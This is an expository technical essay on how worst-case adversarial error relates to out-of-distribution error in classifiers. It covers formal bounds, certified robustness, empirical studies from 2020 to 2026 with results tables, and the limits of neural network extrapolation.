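Testers usually measure robustness to changes that preserve meaning by worst-case error, and out-of-distribution generalisation by average error under a new distribution. An exact relation between the two errors shows when a low worst-case error guarantees a low average error under the new distribution.

### When one error bounds the other

Let $S(x)$ again be the set of permitted versions of $x$. Suppose someone draws a pair $(x, y)$ from $P$, replaces $x$ with some $x'$ in $S(x)$ and keeps the label $y$. They may choose $x'$ by any rule, even one that depends on the model. Each rule produces a new distribution, which we can call a rearrangement of $P$. If $\mathcal{Q}_S$ is the set of all rearrangements, then

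$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{wc}}(f) = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_S}\; \Pr_{(x',y) \sim Q}\big[f(x') \neq y\big].$$

The model can be wrong about $x'$ only if it is wrong about at least one version in $S(x)$, so no rearrangement can have an average error above the worst-case error. The two errors are equal when the rearrangement picks a version the model gets wrong whenever one exists.

When $S(x)$ contains everything within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, the rearrangements form a ball in the $\infty$-Wasserstein distance. The distance between two distributions is the smallest $r$ for which we can turn one into the other without moving any input further than $r$. *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2018) proves the equality for this case, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a general version for other losses. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) applies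 the equality to an attacker who tampers with training data. If the attacker moved each input by at most $\varepsilon$, the clean distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the altered one. Adversarial training on the altered data therefore minimises an upper bound on the error on clean data.

The bound limits how far each input moves, whereas total variation distance measures how much probability moves. Blurring every photograph gives a total variation distance near 1, but it is a rearrangement if $S(x)$ includes the blur. Replacing one photograph in a thousand with a picture of a tapir gives a total variation distance of only about 0.001, but the result is no longer a rearrangement. If a share $\eta$ of the new data has new content and the rest is a rearrangement, all we can say is that

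$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f) \le (1-\eta)\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{wc}}(f) + \eta.$$

With a worst-case error of 10% and 20% new content, the limit is 28%.

Rearrangements also don't change how common each class is, because every example keeps its label. For both reasons, the bound doesn't cover camera-trap pictures from a new location.

Using the bound requires the true worst-case error. An attack may underestimate this error because it finds only some of the damaging versions, but a certificate avoids this problem. One of the digit networks that Tramèr and colleagues examined had a certificate for 87% of test digits. If that figure covers all 10,000 MNIST test digits, Hoeffding's inequality puts the worst-case error below 14.4% with 95% confidence. The average error, measured against the original labels, is then below 14.4% on every rearrangement, including unforeseen ones. However, changes this large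 can make those labels wrong.

It also helps to split the worst-case error into two parts. Since $S(x)$ includes $x$ itself,

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{wc}}(f) = \mathrm{err}_P(f) + \Pr\big[f(x) = y \text{ and } f(x') \neq y \text{ for some } x' \in S(x)\big].$$

The second term is the share of inputs that the model gets right until someone alters them. Invariance removes only this term. If cows, camels and horses are equally common, a classifier that always answers "cow" has a second term of zero, but its worst-case error is 67%, and its error rises to 100% on data without cows.

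### One problem or two

Amich and Eshete (2022), in *Rethinking Machine Learning Robustness via its Link with the Out-of-Distribution Problem*, argue that adversarial examples are a special case of failure to generalise out of distribution. On CIFAR-10, a detector of unfamiliar inputs flagged 90% of the images altered by a one-step gradient attack and 87% of those altered by a multi-step one. Their defence uses a translation network to make flagged images more like the training data before classifying them. It beat earlier defences by about 40 points on CIFAR-10, averaged over four attacks, and raised accuracy on darkened photographs by about 36 points.

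The formal relation supports them in one sense, because worst-case error is an average error under some distribution, usually one that differs from $P$. But the attacker chooses that distribution after finding out where the model fails, whereas a new hospital chooses its scanner for reasons unrelated to the classifier's weaknesses.

The detector provides weaker support because it shows only that the altered images were unfamiliar, not that unfamiliarity caused the errors. It might flag random noise of the same size just as often, even if that noise rarely changed the classifier's answers. The result for darkened photographs doesn't establish a general remedy either, because translation networks of this kind learn from examples of both distributions. A developer would need to know in advance what sort of shift to expect.

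Other researchers attribute both failures to networks' reliance on superficial statistics of their training data. An attacker can alter these statistics deliberately, and a change of surroundings can alter them by accident. For example, a classifier that identifies the coloured digits by colour fails on the test set, and an attacker who is allowed to recolour the digits can make it wrong every time. Neither change affects a classifier that identifies the digits by shape.

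But a reliable feature can be easier to attack than a superficial one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier can use either of two measurements. The texture measurement is $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time everywhere. The background measurement is $+1$ or $-1$, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time in training but 10% after a distribution shift. An attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.2.

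| Accuracy in per cent | Ordinary data | Under attack | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer by texture | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Answer by background | 90 | 90 | 10 |

One rule withstands only the attack, and the other only the shift. This is consistent with the formal relation because the shift changes most backgrounds by 2, ten times the attacker's limit. The example may also help explain why adversarial training did worse than ERM in eight of Robey and colleagues' nine tests. Faint noise can't do much to a large area of colour, so training against it doesn't penalise a network for using background colour.

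Reliance on superficial features can therefore cause both failures, but a shared cause does not make the two properties the same. Experiments are needed to show how often the failures occur together. The main comparisons below date from 2020 to 2023 and use networks that are small by current standards.

### Predicting one from the other

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues tested whether a network's adversarial error predicts its accuracy on new data. They took nine kinds of network pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further on one data set, and tested them on others with the same labels. The shifts included going from photographs to sketches and from one camera-trap location to another. They trained over 31,000 networks and compared 172 pairs of data sets.

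Networks with lower adversarial error tended to have lower error on new data. But adversarial error includes ordinary error, as the split above shows, and ordinary error was the best predictor available from the original data set. To separate the two, Wenzel and colleagues fitted a line that predicted accuracy on new data from ordinary accuracy, and found that adversarial error explained almost none of the remaining variation. Error on synthetically corrupted images also added little, although it was closely related to adversarial error.

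Accuracy on other shifted data sets was the best predictor, even after adjusting for ordinary accuracy. A developer worried about how a model will perform at a new hospital would therefore learn more from testing it on labelled images from a second hospital than from attacking images from the first.

Most of the networks in this study were probably not very robust, since their training used ordinary images and standard augmentation, not adversarial examples. The result shows that small differences in robustness among ordinary networks are uninformative, but it leaves open what happens when a developer trains for robustness directly.

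Augmentation improved several measures at once, but by very different amounts. With full training sets, it cut error by 6.6 percentage points on corrupted images and 2.0 points on new distributions. Adversarial error on the original distribution fell by 0.4 points, and ordinary error fell by 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

### Training for robustness

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) compared training methods on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 classes of object. The table gives the error in per cent on these renditions and on ordinary photographs of the same classes. DeepAugment, which they introduced, distorts training pictures by passing them through an image-processing network with randomly altered weights and internal signals.

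| Network and training | Ordinary photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 |
| ResNet-50, repainted in artistic styles | 8.9 | 58.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8 | 58.7 |

Adversarial training narrowed the gap between the two columns from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because it raised the network's error by 17 points on ordinary photographs and by 5 on renditions. Because the increase was smaller on renditions, the features the network did learn may have carried over unusually well. If ordinarily trained networks follow a line with slope 1 on the probit scale, one with 25.1% error on photographs would get about 86% of renditions wrong. By that standard the adversarially trained network has high effective robustness, but a developer would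 still prefer the ordinary one because it makes fewer errors on both sets.

DeepAugment and AugMix did better because their distortions change texture while leaving shape mostly intact. A painting differs from a photograph in roughly the same way. They were much less useful when the content changed. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada, then tested them in France. Error rates roughly doubled, and no augmentation method helped much. French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, and the augmentations may not have produced anything similar.

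In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2023), Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues examined whether robustness carries over to a new domain. They trained networks, with and without adversarial examples, on all but one domain of each data set, then attacked them on the remaining domain. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 2/255.

The first two columns of numbers in the table show accuracy on unaltered images from the new domain. The last two show the share of correct answers that stayed correct under a strong attack, which is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on unaltered images. All values are percentages.

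| Data | New domain, ordinary training | New domain, adversarial training | Answers surviving, training domains | Answers surviving, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2 | 75.3 | 82 | 75 |
| VLCS | 74.6 | 69.2 | 74 | 68 |
| Office-Home | 58.9 | 52.2 | 73 | 65 |
| Camera traps | 44.1 | 27.5 | 74 | 14 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from the new domain by 5 to 17 points on all four data sets. Most of the resistance to attack carried over on the first three, but nearly all of it disappeared on the camera traps. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains, which is fair for the first three data sets but hardly for the camera traps.

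They also tested certified robustness with randomised smoothing, a method that adds random noise to an image many times and averages the network's predictions. If the leading label has an average probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, no change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, for example, $R$ is 0.64. On PACS, networks kept a good deal of certified accuracy in styles they had not trained on. Visual similarity didn't predict how much. Photographs were the least similar to the other styles, measured by Fréchet inception distance, yet had the highest certified accuracy. Pretraining on photographs, which is common for such networks, could explain this.

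Each certificate covers changes to one image. It can show that the network's answer for a sketch will stay the same when noise is added, but not that the answer is right, so a developer still needs labelled sketches to measure the network's accuracy.

### Training for new data

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, asked the reverse question, whether methods designed for OOD generalisation also make models robust. They trained language models on natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and on question answering, where it copies the answer from a passage. They compared ordinary training with four alternatives: adding other data sets, augmenting the data, discouraging known biases, and filtering the data to keep only the tenth of the examples that are hardest for simple models.

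The table gives three accuracies in per cent: accuracy on the original test data, average accuracy across several new data sets, and average accuracy across six kinds of altered input, such as swapped characters or synonyms.

| Training | Inference: original | Inference: new data | Inference: altered | Questions: original | Questions: new data | Questions: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6 | 61.7 | 79.7 | 63.8 | 32.9 | 59.5 |
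| More data sets | 87.8 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 65.1 | 42.7 | 61.0 |
| Augmentation | 87.2 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 32.4 | 60.5 |
| Bias reduction | 81.8 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 64.6 | 34.3 | 60.6 |
| Filtering | 62.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 49.6 | 21.4 | 47.4 |

Adding data sets raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on new question-answering data but by only 1.4 points on altered questions. Filtering gave the best score on new inference data but by far the worst on altered inputs.

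The detailed scores make this contrast less clear. The entire gain on new data came from HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that share many words. It catches models that treat shared words as proof that one sentence follows from the other. The average on the other seven tests was 68.4% both with and without filtering. Filtering removes examples that a model can solve by simple clues, so an improvement on HANS is expected and isn't evidence of better generalisation to every kind of new data.

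The filtered model's low score on altered inputs is also a misleading sign of sensitivity. With ordinary training, accuracy on the inference task fell by about 10 points when the inputs were altered. The filtered model scored only 62.6% even on the original test data, and slightly higher on altered inputs. (The increase is odd, and may mean that the two scores come from different samples.) An automated attack needed about 51 attempts to fool the filtered model and 54 to fool the ordinary one, a small difference. Filtering mainly made the model worse at the task, which lowered its accuracy on altered inputs too.

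Gokhale and colleagues trained digit classifiers on between 1,000 and 10,000 MNIST images, and found that accuracy on new kinds of digits rose together with robustness. The amount of data probably explains both increases. A correlation among models trained on the same amount of data would be better evidence that improving one property improves the other.

### Correct answers outside the training range

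In all these tests, the correct answers were labels or pieces of text of a kind the model had learned to give. Invariance is of little use in tasks that require an answer beyond anything in the training data.

Invariance can extend an answer to new inputs only if the network has already learned that answer. Suppose a network has to learn $y = x^2$ from examples between $-3$ and 3. A developer could build in the symmetry that $x$ and $-x$ have the same square, so that the network could use what it learned about 2 to answer for $-2$. But the symmetry doesn't help with 6, because $-6$ is also outside the range.

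The shape of the network's function then determines what it outputs. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero or a linear function of their input, whichever is larger. With one hidden layer and a single input, the network computes

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i a_i \max(0,\, w_i x + b_i).$$

Each unit has one kink and is straight on either side of it, so the whole function consists of straight pieces. Within the training range, short pieces can follow the curve closely. A straight line between two points on the curve a distance $h$ apart misses $x^2$ by at most $h^2/4$, so twelve pieces of width 0.5 can stay within 0.0625 of it. Beyond the last kink, the network continues in a straight line for ever. If it leaves the range along the tangent at 3, it outputs $6x - 9$, and its error is

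$$x^2 - (6x - 9) = (x-3)^2.$$

This is 9 at $x = 6$ and 38,809 at $x = 200$. More examples between $-3$ and 3 would improve the fit there but give no information about where the line should bend outside that range.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, ran this experiment with several kinds of unit. A network of GELUs, smooth relatives of the ReLU that are common in language models, also became nearly straight on both sides. At $x = 200$ it output about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. By contrast, they report that a ReLU network can learn $|x|$ from a range that includes zero and extrapolate with essentially no error, because $|x|$ is made of two straight pieces.

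They conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. An approximation can be arbitrarily accurate within the training range and still fail beyond it. Having the right structure isn't enough, because the data must also determine the details. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but training examples that cover only three teeth don't determine where the other 47 are.

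In another of their experiments, the correct answer was $1/r^2$, where $r$ is a point's distance from the origin, so direction didn't matter. They trained networks that received only $r$ and were therefore exactly invariant to rotation. The error was about the same in new directions (0.046) as on familiar data (0.049), but at new distances it was 4.88, twice the 2.42 of networks without the built-in invariance. Rocha and colleagues explain this by a general rule that an output is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. Here, only the distance passes through a fitted component.

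Rocha and colleagues instead search for a formula and then execute it. From 1,200 points in a small region, their search recovered $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ exactly. When they removed sine from the available operations, the search returned a wrong formula. The method therefore depends on people supplying the right operations, although Rocha and colleagues argue that ordinary networks also depend on their designers' choices, but less visibly.

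The strongest objection is that a correct answer often doesn't require an exact rule. Suppose the question is whether $x^2$ is greater than 4. A network that outputs $6x - 9$ for every $x$ above 3 answers correctly there, even where its estimate of $x^2$ is wrong by thousands. Rocha and colleagues could reply that the question is really whether $|x|$ is greater than 2, which straight pieces can represent exactly. But a network that put the boundary at 2.01 would still be right about every input outside the training range, without having the exact rule.

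Their conditions for refuting the claim exclude most such cases, because a counterexample must agree exactly with the underlying process under adversarially chosen shifts, and high accuracy on new data doesn't count. By that standard the claim is close to true by definition, and it has little bearing on classifiers, which can be useful without being exact. The best kind of network in Wenzel and colleagues' study classified 64% of images from new distributions correctly, presumably without an exact rule for what makes something a dog or a chair.

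Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is not a theorem, and they limit the claim about ever-growing errors to networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalisation. They cite other work, covering eight data sets, on networks with high-dimensional inputs. As those inputs became less like the training data, the outputs instead moved towards a single constant, much like the classifier that always answers "cow".

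Exactness matters more when a task has many steps. If each step adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$ and can multiply earlier errors by up to $L$, the total error after $n$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $L = 2$, this limit is about 105 after 20 steps, whereas exact steps add no error. A neural network can still contribute to an exact solution by writing a program that a computer then runs, because the criterion applies to how the system computes the answer, not to how it found the method. Rocha and colleagues cite a comparison between models that wrote programs and models that predicted the answer directly on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules. The programs were better at precise calculation and at combining several ideas, while direct prediction was better at puzzles that depended on fuzzier visual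 concepts.
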